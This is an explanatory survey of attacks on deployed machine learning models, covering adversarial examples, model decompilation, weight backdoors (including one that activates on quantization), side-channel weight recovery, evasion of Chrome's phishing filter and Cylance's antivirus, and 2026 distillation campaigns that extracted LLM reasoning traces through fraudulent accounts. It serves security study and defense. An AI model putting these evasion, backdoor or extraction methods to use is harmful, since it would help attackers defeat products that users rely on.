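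The team used nine converted classifiers to make adversarial pictures, then tested the pictures on the original models. For comparison, they did the same with surrogates tuned from similar public models. They limited the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each picture's pixel values. For five of the nine classifiers, the table gives the share of correctly recognized pictures that the original model misclassified after the changes.

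| Classifier | Converted model, limit 0.01 | Converted model, limit 0.1 | Converted model, limit 1.0 | Surrogate, limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 90% | 96% | over 99% | 11% |
| Plants | 73% | 81% | over 99% | 41% |
| Skin cancer | 2% | 21% | 100% | 3% |
| Sign language | 1% | 32% | 100% | 13% |
| Plant disease | 1% | 15% | 100% | 2% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasize that the converted model of general objects did far better than a surrogate even with a change a hundred times smaller, but that was the best of the nine cases. For four of the classifiers, the smallest change worked less than 3% of the time. With the largest change allowed, though, the converted models clearly beat the surrogates every time, and attempts to obtain a particular wrong label succeeded 72% to nearly 100% of the time.

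The smallest changes might not survive in a real photograph. On a scale where full brightness is 1, a total change of 0.01 spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel color picture moves each color value by less than a hundredth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, and saving the picture would round most of that away. At a limit of 1.0, the average change is about two thirds of a level, and more of it would survive.

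An attacker can do all of this with only their own copy of the app, but to attack someone else, they still have to get the altered picture to the model on that person's phone. Huang and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that an attacker can do this, because users normally choose what they photograph. Someone who wants to fool a face check on their own phone doesn't have this problem.

### Models compiled into machine code

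Some developers ship a model as a compiled program instead of a model file. A deep learning compiler such as TVM produces the program by turning each operation of the network into machine code for a particular processor. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a decompiler that turns such programs back into PyTorch models. The attacker needs the complete program and must be able to run it and watch its memory, which is usually possible on a device they own.

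NeuroDeX first uses Ghidra, a general tool for making machine code readable. For each function, a language model then picks the matching operation from a list of candidates. Constants in the code also help identify operations. For example, a function that repeatedly multiplies by 0.020408, or about 1/49, is averaging over 7-by-7 squares of numbers.

NeuroDeX works out some of the remaining settings by arithmetic. A convolution slides a small window over a picture, and the height of its output is

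O = ⌊(I + 2P − K)/S⌋ + 1,

where I is the input height, K the height of the window, P the number of empty rows added at the top and bottom, S the step size, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the input has 224 rows, the output has 112 and the window has three. A step of 1 would give at least 222 rows. A step of 2 with no empty rows gives 111, and with one empty row it gives the correct 112. The decompiler tries small values in order until one fits.

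NeuroDeX also runs the program on an arbitrary valid input and records where in memory each function reads and writes. If one function writes its output where another reads its input, the two operations are connected. It also copies the weights from memory.

The researchers tested NeuroDeX on 96 programs compiled from 12 common models. For the 88 unquantized programs, the recovered models gave practically the same answers as the originals after the researchers corrected a few errors. About half the mistakes in identifying operations required a person to check the code. The main analysis took between 41 seconds and about five minutes for the four models they timed. The other eight programs used quantized weights, and their recovered copies chose the same label as the original for 72% of inputs on average, but only 26% in the worst case.

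A developer could make this harder by scrambling the machine code. Li and colleagues expect this to defeat parts of NeuroDeX, but note that the compilers don't offer it and that it could slow the model down. They tested only vision models. Language models on phones typically keep their weights in a separate file, so an attacker who wants those weights doesn't need a decompiler.

### Altering the weights

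The standard tools treat a packaged model as read-only, but this doesn't prevent anyone from changing the file. TensorFlow Lite files follow a published layout. *THEMIS* describes how to use that layout to generate code that reads every part of a model, then add functions that write new values to those parts.

Choosing which values to change is harder, at least in a deep network. In an adversarial weight attack, the attacker overwrites selected parameters to make the model misbehave, often only when a trigger appears in the input. With the spam classifier, the attacker can simply pick a word in the vocabulary that hardly anyone uses and give it a weight of −10. Ordinary messages get the same scores as before, but including the word in a spam message with a sum of 2.2 lowers the sum to −7.8 and the spam score from 0.90 to 0.0004. In a deep network, a single weight can affect the answers to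 many inputs, so the attacker has to find weights that can change without noticeably worsening the model's other answers. According to *Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022), earlier attacks relied heavily on gradients to do this.

TYPHON, published in 2026, does not need gradients. According to Huang and colleagues, the tool builds a writable copy of an app's model and calculates the malicious weights without training. It can make the model less accurate or add a backdoor that preserves its answers to ordinary inputs. They say the main remaining difficulty is locating the right weights. They also call TYPHON the first practical attack of its kind, though some of them helped create it.

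*Beyond the Model* (2023) presents an attack on the code that prepares inputs for the model, for instance by resizing or rotating a picture, and leaves the weights unchanged. It worked on 261 of 320 apps that used ML Kit, Google's machine learning toolkit, and required no understanding of the model. *MalModel* (2024) hides malicious software in a model's parameters. In a real app, the hidden code could download files, read text messages and take screenshots, and none of the scanners on the checking service VirusTotal detected it. The attack worked on 41% of apps with models on the device.

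These percentages measure how often researchers could build a working altered app. To harm someone else, an attacker would have to persuade them to install the altered app or already control their phone. The edit to Apple's weights similarly worked only on a jailbroken device. Huang and colleagues regard repackaging an app as detectable and impractical once the original is on users' phones.

A developer could also unknowingly distribute a tampered model. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Ma and others hid a backdoor that stays inactive in the full-precision model and activates when quantization rounds the weights. An attacker could publish such a model and wait for app developers to convert it. Tests on the published version would miss the backdoor, so the developer would have to test the converted model as well.

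### Power, magnetic fields and timing

The maker of the mailroom camera might lock the camera's chip so that nobody can read the firmware. But the chip's power use and the weak electromagnetic field it gives off still vary with what it is computing as it runs the model. Signals like these, and the time a computation takes, are called side channels.

A network's structure is the easier part to recover. The chip computes the layers one after another, and layers of different types and sizes leave different patterns in a recording. Timing can help identify the activation function, because calculating an exponential usually takes longer than comparing a number with zero.

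In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia and Xiao (2021) measured the magnetic field around a graphics processor's power cable with a $3 sensor. They recovered the detailed structure of the networks running on the processor, including many random designs, but not the weights. An attacker who knows the structure can build a better surrogate, and might recognize the public model the developer started from.

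Recovering weights requires a signal that depends on the numbers themselves. Many chips use slightly more power when a number has more ones in binary. The attacker gives the device known inputs, guesses one weight, and calculates how many ones each product of input and weight would contain. The guess that best matches the measured power is probably right. For example:

| Guessed weight | Ones in the product for input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 | Input 7 |
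|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the power is low for inputs 1 and 3, highest for 5 and in between for 7, the weight is 3. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker needs many more inputs. But they can test each weight separately, so a network with 1,000 eight-bit weights takes at most 256,000 guesses, rather than the 256^1000 needed to try every combination.

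Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, recovered almost everything about simple layered networks from side channels: the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions, the number of output classes and the weights. They did this by recording signals, without interfering with the device. Once they knew the network, they could also recover its input from a single measurement. An attacker can extract weights from a camera they have bought, but to recover images of someone's letters they would have to measure the camera in that person's mailroom.

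Huang and colleagues describe two attacks from 2024 on models that run on users' devices. In the first, Liu and Wang recorded the power use of public models with a power monitor, trained a program to recognize the models' structures from these recordings, and used it to infer the structure of another model. They did not need to put malicious code on the target device. The second attack, DeepCache, requires no measuring equipment, but its software must run on the same processor as the model. It fills the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, with its own data. After the model runs, it checks which of that data the model has pushed out, which reveals the model's operations and their settings.

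All of these attacks require either access to the hardware or a program on the device. Phone apps with readable model files are unlikely targets because copying the file is much easier. Side channels matter most for products that block easier methods.

Masking hides a chip's power use by mixing random numbers into each calculation. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of machine learning on microcontrollers, the small chips in many household devices, which finds that masking is too demanding for these chips. Locks that prevent reading the memory are practical on these chips, but they don't stop the chips from leaking signals. This leaves cheap devices vulnerable, because an attacker can easily buy one and measure it at home.

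### Encryption and keys tied to an app

An app has to decrypt its model to run it, so an attacker can look for the decrypted copy in the device's memory. THEMIS gives two reasons why this often fails. In some cases, the copy lacked the descriptions of inputs and outputs needed to use it, which the researchers addressed by recording the app's function calls while it used the model. In others, an unfamiliar decryption function left the memory they were watching empty, so unusual encryption adds work for the attacker. These tests needed only a phone that the researchers controlled.

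MMGuard, a tool from 2021, tries to make a copied model useless outside its app. It rewrites the model so that the weights work only with a key derived from the app's signature and its owner's. When the app starts, it also computes a short fingerprint of the model and stops if the model has changed. However, Huang and colleagues point out that the key and the check both depend on code running on the attacker's phone, where the attacker can study or change it.

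### Disguising the model

Several of the researchers behind REOM also developed ModelObfuscator (2023), a tool that renames a model's operations, hides its parameters, and adds decoy connections and layers. It works against tools that read the model file. A year later, members of the team showed they could bypass it by running the model and observing each operation, since an obfuscated model still has to perform the correct computation.

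Their next tool, DynaMO, also changes the weights, and compensates for each change in another operation. A simple version would store the spam classifier's weights at twice their true size and halve the sum later, so that neither step alone reveals the true weights. Huang and colleagues report that an attacker could extract 52.52% of the weights with DynaMO, down from 98.76%. Some attackers don't need the exact values, though. For example, a spammer would choose the same words with the doubled weights as with the originals.

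Another tool from the same group replaces the model file with generated C and C++ code, so an attacker would have to decompile the app. NeuroDeX targets the output of other compilers, so its results don't show how well this protection would work. As with the theoretical limit on perfect disguises, none of these tools stops an attacker from running the model and learning from its answers.

### Isolating the model in hardware

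A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that keeps its code and data separate from the rest of the device, including the operating system. If the model is decrypted only there, someone who controls the rest of the device can't simply copy it from ordinary memory. THEMIS describes model theft as theoretically unsolvable without such system-level protections. The strongest argument for isolation is that encryption and obfuscation both leave a working model in memory that the attacker controls.

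The isolated part of a phone often has little memory and limited access to the graphics processor or AI chip, so many designs run only some of the computation there and the rest outside. In one design, NNSplitter, the isolated part holds 0.002% of the weights, or 20 in a model with a million. Without them the model is only 10% accurate, so it is useless to a casual thief, but a determined one might be able to repair so few weights with further training.

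ArrowMatch, a 2025 attack, exploits the fact that developers often build private language models by adjusting public ones. Suppose the public model contains the lists of weights (3, 4) and (4, −3), and the private model changes them slightly to (3.1, 4.0) and (3.9, −3.0). The split design disguises the private lists before they leave the isolated area by multiplying each by a secret number and shuffling them. The attacker sees (7.8, −6.0) and (1.55, 2.0).

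Multiplying a list by a positive number changes its length but not its direction. The cosine between (7.8, −6.0) and the public (4, −3) is 0.9999, and with (3, 4) it is about −0.01, so the attacker can match (7.8, −6.0) to (4, −3). Scaling (7.8, −6.0) down to the length of (4, −3) gives about (3.96, −3.05), which is close to the private weights. Real models have far longer lists, and unrelated long lists rarely point in nearly the same direction. The attack reads weights outside the isolated area, so the attacker can carry it out on their own device.

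The ArrowMatch paper also proposes a defense, ArrowCloak, which randomizes the directions too. Undoing this inside the isolated area took about 41% of the running time. TEESlice is more thorough because it divides the model before training. The public part stays outside, and the developer trains small private parts that fit inside. An attacker therefore learns nothing new by comparing the exposed weights with the public model.

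Keeping the whole model inside an isolated environment rules out ArrowMatch's comparison. TZ-LLM (2026) does this for language models with TrustZone, the isolation technology in Arm processors. It loads the weights in stages and includes a small driver that lets the isolated environment use the phone's AI chip. Huang and colleagues list the drawbacks of this approach and of the other protections.

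| Protection | Extra time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| MMGuard | 449 milliseconds at startup on average | worked on 37 of 43 apps |
| ModelObfuscator | about 1% | about 20% more memory; app 3.2 to 59.8 MB larger |
| DynaMO | "modest" for obfuscation in general | 28.1% more memory |
| ArrowCloak | about 46% more than the same split without the disguise | needs an isolated area |
| TZ-LLM | 5.2% to 28.3% before the first token; 1.3% to 4.9% after that | needs an isolated area and access to the AI chip |

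If a phone normally takes one second to begin an answer and ten more to finish it, TZ-LLM would lengthen the total from 11 seconds to between 11.2 and 11.8. ArrowCloak's figure has a different baseline, so the two are not directly comparable. But full isolation no longer looks too slow for a language model, and that apparent slowness was the main reason to accept the risks of splitting the model.

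Availability is a bigger obstacle. Huang and colleagues find that phones still lack a widely adopted system that would let ordinary developers run different kinds of models in isolation. Isolation also doesn't stop the chip from leaking information through its power use or timing, and it doesn't hide the model's answers. An attacker can query an isolated model much as they would a hosted one, but on their own phone, without being billed or logged.

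Research on defenses has largely neglected adversarial examples. In a review of 71 papers, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a third of the papers on attacks concern adversarial examples, but none of the papers on defenses do. Half of the proposed defenses for models on devices protect the owner's intellectual property.

### Watermarks

A watermark helps an owner recognize a stolen model. The owner trains or edits the model to give chosen answers to secret trigger inputs, such as pictures with a small square in one corner, and later tries those inputs on a suspect app. If the app's model has ten classes, it might give the chosen answer to 16 of 20 triggers. An unrelated model answering at random would match at least 16 less than once in a trillion attempts.

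THEMIS adds such watermarks to finished apps. Its designers want app stores to do this for developers, who may lack the expertise. The tool extracts the model, makes it writable, changes some of its weights and rebuilds the app. It worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, or 81%. It failed mainly on apps that use unfamiliar decryption functions or resist repackaging. An app store working with the developer could avoid the repackaging problem.

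In the researchers' tests, more than 80% of the triggers worked, but Huang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 12.76% when the model's labels were missing. That is a large loss for an app that classifies skin cancers. The watermark must also keep working after a thief alters the model. The designers argue that adding a second watermark would not erase the first, but Huang and colleagues warn that converting the model to another format, or changing its inputs and outputs inside the new app, could disrupt the secret answers while leaving ordinary ones intact.

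An owner can check a suspect app for a watermark by using the app, without access to the thief's files. But the owner must first suspect the app, and can't test a stolen model that the thief uses only in private. A watermark also doesn't stop the thief from using white-box access to the stolen model to craft inputs that fool the original.

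## Case reports of products that were probed

A model in a real product rarely works alone. A server may check its answers, an update may replace it, and its owner can respond to an attack. Reports on individual products show what happened after outsiders defeated or copied a model. Five such products are the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, the Cylance antivirus program, Proofpoint's mail filter, Tesla's Autopilot and Apple's image-matching system NeuralHash. Those who studied them were academics, security firms and independent developers, not criminals.

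### The phishing filter in Chrome

A phishing page imitates a bank or another trusted site to steal passwords. Chrome compares each address with a list of known phishing pages, but new pages aren't on the list yet, so Google also put a classifier inside the browser. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, Liang, Su and colleagues (2016) extracted the classifier from Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, by reading the code and watching the program run.

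The filter was a larger relative of our spam classifier. It had a constant and 2,129 further rules, each of which multiplied a weight by the values of one to four features, such as a phrase on the page or part of its address:

z = W₁ + Σ Wᵢ × (product of the feature values in rule i).

For example, one rule had two features and a weight of −1.27, so it could lower the sum only if a page had both features. The filter converted z into a probability as the spam classifier did and treated a page as suspicious if the probability was at least 0.5.

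The filter's weights were readable in memory, but Google had tried to hide the features by storing each one as a hash, a code that nobody can turn back into the original text. Anyone can still hash a guess and see whether the codes match. The researchers took guesses from collections of text and web addresses, and tried combinations of letters. They identified 815 of the 1,009 features, mostly within hours, which gave them 84.8% of the rules in full.

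Liang and colleagues then altered 100 recent phishing pages. Adding features typical of legitimate pages got all 100 past the filter, and so did removing suspicious features. An imitation of a bank's login page had a score of 0.9986, or a sum of about 6.6. Adding six phrases lowered the sum to about −1.0 and the score to 0.2784. Because a page can contain text that visitors don't see, a phishing page can evade the filter and still work and look right. According to the paper, Google's developers had thought this was impossible.

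The filter also determined which pages Google's servers checked. If a page's score was too high, Chrome sent its address to Google and blocked the page only if Google confirmed the suspicion. A page that got past the readable model in the browser therefore also avoided the hidden checks on the server, although Google could still learn about it in other ways.

Liang and colleagues left out some details to hinder misuse and mention no reply from Google. Google later added a second classifier, which uses a screenshot of the page. The browser shrinks the screenshot to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it to 224 by 224 and passes it to a neural network that scores it for 18 types of phishing. In a follow-up from the same university, *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), Miao, Feng and colleagues copied this 3 MB network from the computer's memory and rebuilt it in a format that supports gradients.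 Shrinking the screenshot made the attack harder because any change to the full-size page had to remain effective at the smaller size. They still got all 135 of their test pages past the image classifier, with an average of 10.7 minutes of computing per page.

The changes were hard to see. The researchers showed original and altered pages to 23 computer science students. The students correctly pointed out altered areas in 34% of viewings of altered pages, but they also reported alterations in 33% of viewings of original pages. The tests ran on a modified copy of Chromium because the browser normally doesn't classify pages on a local server.

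Miao and colleagues also found that the 2016 method still worked on the older classifier seven years after the method was published. They suggested retraining the image classifier on altered pages. After training on 50 of these pages, it caught the other 85, but nobody had adapted those 85 to the retrained model.

### Cylance's antivirus model

Cylance sold an antivirus program whose neural network ran on the customer's computer and classified program files as harmful or harmless. In July 2019, the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to get most harmful files past it. One of the firm's founders told SearchSecurity that the work took about a week, including the write-up (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*).

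Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers started with the logs of Cylance's program. With detailed logging switched on, the program recorded each file's score, from −1000 for the most harmful files to 1000 for the most harmless, so the researchers could see whether a change to a file had helped. They then found the encrypted model inside one of the program's software libraries. The key was also in the code, but they didn't need it to test files. They wrote a small program that called Cylance's library, which loaded the model and returned scores.

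The network measured 7,000 features of a file, many of which depended on pieces of text that are easy to add without changing what the program does. Cylance had also built in exceptions for certain families of programs, including a popular online game. The researchers guessed that text from that game might raise the network's score. When they appended the game's text to a known hacking tool, the tool's score rose from −852 to 999. With a refined version of the method, 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%) passed as harmless.

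Skylight did not warn Cylance before publishing, because it considered the method a way around the product rather than a software vulnerability. Cylance announced a fix three days later. It added checks for tampering, limited how much any group of features could count in the model, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance also rejected the description "universal bypass". In its own tests, the method worked about half the time.

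The difference between 50% and 89% matters little in practice, because an attacker can check a file on their own copy of the program before using it. The CERT Coordination Center, a US group that helps coordinate responses to software flaws, also judged in its advisory *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that the attack would take little effort at either rate. It expected the patch to stop the published text from working and to make similar tricks harder, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It advised customers to add other kinds of detection.

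Cylance said it had fully fixed the problem and sent the patch to customers automatically. On September 7, however, Skylight Cyber reported that the method still worked on the home edition. It had not been able to check the business edition. In the same update it published the name of the game and the list of text, which must have increased the risk to anyone still using the home edition.

### Spam scores in Proofpoint's message headers

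Proofpoint's mail filter wrote its spam scores into message headers, where customers could use them in other software. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the entry for this weakness in a public catalog of security flaws, describes how outsiders could collect these scores and train a copy of the model on them. Researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security did this, used the copy to learn how to word an email so that the real filter would score it favorably, and released their code.

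Strangers could read the headers because some customers' mail systems accepted messages for addresses that didn't exist, passed them through the filter and then returned them to the sender with the scores still attached. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) therefore recommends a setting that rejects mail to unknown addresses before this can happen. Customers can also remove the header, which the company says doesn't make the filter less effective.

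The returned messages could give a sender outside the organization something close to query access with scores, rather than indirect access, where the sender sees only whether a message arrives. Nobody had designed the returned mail as a way to query the model. Limits on an official interface would not have helped, because none was involved.

Accounts differ on how much a spammer would have gained. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces the case from MITRE's ATLAS, describes emails that the live system failed to detect. Proofpoint replied that the copied score was an interim one that the product did not use directly to block spam. It added that it updated its rules every five minutes and that most customers also had a newer engine that adapted to each recipient. Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

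Both accounts could be right if a good interim score usually led to a good final one. The frequent updates would spoil a copy only if they changed how the filter treated the words the spammer relied on. The newer engine seems a stronger defense than the updates, because a copy trained on one recipient's scores may not predict another's. The copied model dealt only with spam, and Proofpoint used other methods to detect malicious software.

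### Tesla's cameras, wipers and lanes

Keen Security Lab is a research team at Tencent, a Chinese technology company that was a Tesla shareholder at the time, as Iris Deng noted in the *South China Morning Post*. The team had already shown that it could break into Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, over a wireless connection. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), the team used that access on a Model S to study the neural networks that process the camera images.

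One Tesla network controlled the wipers. It took a camera image and output a score from 0 to 1 for whether the windshield was wet. The car's software was unencrypted, but Tesla had converted the network's values to integers and compiled parts of it, so the researchers treated it as a black box. They replaced the camera's image with their own and read the score.

Each test took at least a second, so one full two-sided gradient estimate for an image of 1,280 by 960 pixels would have taken about 28 days. The researchers instead started with 50 random patterns of noise and improved them in rounds. In each round, they moved every pattern toward its own best version so far and toward the best version any pattern had reached. This raised the score of one image from 0.0113 to 0.8204, with changes that people could hardly see, and the wipers started.

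Nobody can add noise to individual pixels on a real street, so the researchers put a television in front of the car, displayed computer-generated textures on it and used the car's own scores to search for better ones. They found a texture that turned on the wipers when the car was dry.

They also tried to hide lane markings from Autopilot. This worked only with patches around the line that a driver would probably notice, and they concluded that the lane recognition was robust against this kind of attack. Creating a fake lane was easier. They put a few small stickers on the road at an intersection, and Autopilot took them for the continuation of its lane and steered the car toward the oncoming side. The paper shows this at one intersection and gives no success rate.

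The stickers and the television work on a car that nobody has broken into. The researchers needed to break in only to study the networks and, in a separate demonstration, to steer the car with a game controller. That demonstration attacked the car's internal messages and didn't fool a model.

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies next to its own summary. Tesla called the wiper test unrealistic and said the automatic setting was still in beta. On the stickers, it said that drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should always be prepared to do so. Tesla had fixed the main weakness behind the steering demonstration through software updates before the team reported it. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla did not consider the report eligible for a reward but praised the effort and skill behind it. NDTV reported that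 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also praised the findings.

Tesla's answer on the stickers is reasonable for a system that requires an attentive driver, but it depends on the driver noticing in time and would not apply to a car without one. The researchers suggested that the car should recognize when a lane leads into oncoming traffic and ignore it, which wouldn't require retraining the network.

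### NeuralHash and forced matches

In August 2021, Apple announced that when users uploaded photos to iCloud, it would compare them with a database of known child abuse images. NeuralHash, the part that ran on the device, turned each photo into a 96-bit code. Ordinary hashes change completely if one pixel changes, but NeuralHash's code was supposed to stay the same when someone resized or cropped a picture.

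A neural network with 1.8 million parameters first describes the photo with 128 numbers. NeuralHash then computes 96 weighted sums of these numbers and writes a 1 for each positive sum and a 0 for the others. Suppose a toy version describes a picture with just two numbers, 0.5 and 0.2, and computes three sums:

- 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which gives a 1;
- −0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = −0.1, which gives a 0;
- 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which gives a 1.

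The code is 101. An attacker who wants 111 must change the picture so the second sum becomes positive and the others stay positive. Raising the second number from 0.2 to 0.3 is enough, and the network's gradient shows which pixels to change.

Apple (2021) had said that security researchers could inspect NeuralHash in the operating system. On August 18, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar announced that NeuralHash had been there since at least iOS 14.3. In a post that iHorseHead copied to a forum, the developer described finding it under disguised names and rebuilding it in Python. Gizmodo reported that within a couple of hours someone else had used the code to make a collision, two different pictures with the same hash.

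A day later, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two pairs of unaltered pictures with matching hashes in ImageNet, a large public collection. A million pictures form about half a trillion pairs, so searching a collection that large can find a few accidental matches even if a match between any two given pictures is extremely unlikely.

In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues measured how often an attacker could force a match. They took NeuralHash from a Mac and used 20,580 pictures of dogs in place of the secret database. They altered 10,000 other photos and gave 90.81% of them the same hash as one of the dog pictures. For each photo, they chose the dog picture whose hash was already closest, so an attacker who needs one particular hash might succeed less often. Many of the altered photos had patches of color, some conspicuous.

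Apple told reporters that the developer had found a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). The cryptographer Matthew Green expected the final version to have collisions too. The researcher Nicholas Weaver thought attackers could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers. The Educated Guesswork blog post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* also argued that the discovery changed little.

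Apple's design supports the view that forced matches are less alarming than they seem. Apple planned to look at an account only after about 30 matches. It would then check the matching pictures with a second, independent hash on its servers before having people review them. The threshold protects against accidental matches, but an attacker could send someone 30 altered pictures. The second hash is better protection because it never leaves Apple's servers, so the attacker can't test pictures against it.

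None of these checks would catch an illegal picture that someone had changed to avoid a match, because only pictures that NeuralHash had already matched would have gone on to the second hash and the reviewers. Struppek and colleagues found that slight changes, including standard image edits, could prevent a match. They also found that a hash reveals something about the picture it came from.

Apple never put the system into use. KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* reported that Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, saying that companies did not need to comb through personal data to protect children. According to the summary in IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), the reasons Apple gave in 2023 were new opportunities for data thieves and the risk of bulk surveillance, not the collisions.

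### What the outsiders worked from

| Product | What outsiders used | How the maker responded |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's phishing filter | the shipped model | later added a second classifier; no recorded reply in 2016 |
| Cylance | the shipped model, and scores in a log | announced a fix in three days; disputed how general the method was |
| Proofpoint | scores in the headers of returned mail | rated the severity low; advised customers to change settings |
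| Tesla Autopilot | answers from a model in the researchers' own car | called the wiper and lane tests unrealistic |
| NeuralHash | the shipped model | said it was not the final version; later dropped the plan for other reasons |

Proofpoint's was the only case in which the outsiders never had the model, but they did have its scores. The Tesla researchers worked only from the model's answers, which they could read only because they controlled the car's computer. A driver would have seen just the wipers moving. None of the five attacks depended on answers the product was meant to give outsiders.

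The makers had obscured four of the five models. Google hashed the features, Cylance encrypted the file, Apple hid its code under misleading names, and Tesla compiled parts of its network. These measures slowed the outsiders, but not by much in the cases where they recorded the delay. Tesla's network may have been the best protected, since the researchers never read its parameters, but they could still test it as often as they liked.

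### How a case comes to be published

These cases can't show what share of products would resist a similar effort, because researchers who fail to defeat a product seldom have anything to publish. If security firms had tried 50 antivirus programs and defeated only one, the published report could look just like Skylight's. Keen Security Lab couldn't hide lane markings without alerting the driver, and that failure was published because it was part of a paper with more striking results.

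Researchers also choose products they can easily get. Skylight's founder told SearchSecurity that Cylance was well known, relied almost entirely on machine learning and was easy to download. The firm had tried to obtain a competitor's product, CrowdStrike, but found that harder. Shipped models may be so common among the cases because anyone can install them and work on them undisturbed, rather than because they are easier to defeat once an attacker has access.

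The lack of criminals in these case reports is harder to interpret. PromptRiskDB reproduces the ATLAS entries for Proofpoint and Cylance, the latter as *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, and both describe the case as an exercise, not an incident. Tesla stated that it had never seen a customer affected by any of Keen Security Lab's research. But a criminal with a working method has good reason to keep it secret, and the product may not record its use. Chrome, for example, sent Google only the addresses of pages that its filter flagged as suspicious, so a phishing page that evaded the filter would not have appeared in those reports.

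## Distillation campaigns against hosted language models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In 2026, Anthropic, Google and three US government agencies reported that competitors were also distilling hosted language models without permission, in several cases through thousands of fraudulent accounts. These campaigns are the largest known use of query access to copy models. Unlike the researchers who fooled Chrome's phishing filter or Cylance's antivirus program, the people behind these campaigns wanted the results for their own products and faced providers who were trying to stop them.

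### How outputs become training data

To distill a hosted model, a company sends it a large number of prompts and stores each answer next to its prompt. It then trains a student to write the same answers. If the teacher answered the prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, training changes the student's parameters θ to shrink

L = −Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p_θ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so the student changes most where it was least likely to write what the teacher wrote. It ends up behaving more like the teacher, but without the teacher's parameters, which researchers can compute exactly only for much smaller networks.

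Suppose a prompt asks how many handshakes take place if 12 people all shake hands with each other. A teacher that returns only "66" gives the student almost nothing to imitate. If the teacher first writes that each person shakes 11 hands, that 12 × 11 = 132 counts every handshake twice, and that half of 132 is 66, the student gets a few dozen tokens, most of which would also help it solve the problem for 13 people. This step-by-step text is called a reasoning trace, and for a hard problem it can run to thousands of tokens. What the student learns may also carry over to other subjects. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the collected exchanges contain little about either.

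Providers therefore try to hide the traces. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models give customers the full answer but only a summary of the reasoning behind it (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*). The providers also return the full trace in encrypted form, for the customer's software to send back with the next request. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that outsiders could read this encrypted reasoning at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The encrypted reasoning in session logs that developers had posted publicly contained 182 credentials, such as passwords and service keys.

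The campaigns also collected outputs that don't depend on reasoning traces. Some accounts had Claude grade other models' answers. A company can use those grades to train its own model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Other accounts had Claude write practice tasks or clean up training data. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to prevent this, because the grades, tasks and cleaned data are the answers the customer asked for.

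### What the accusers reported

Accusations of unauthorized distillation began in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with the best American ones. Early in 2026, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three targeted reasoning, coding or the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

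In April, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based organizations of similar campaigns in a memo, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic's September report gave figures for five companies. The last column shows each total divided by the number of days it covers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
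|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The total, about 190 million, is more than ten times February's, though some of the increase may come from better detection. The figures count exchanges with Claude, not training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi replayed its customers' past sessions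 through Claude to produce training data, but apparently did not show them Claude's answers.

Forwarding requests also exposed the customers, who had no way of knowing that a second company was receiving their data. One request to DeepSeek, for example, passed on working credentials for a Russian government database.

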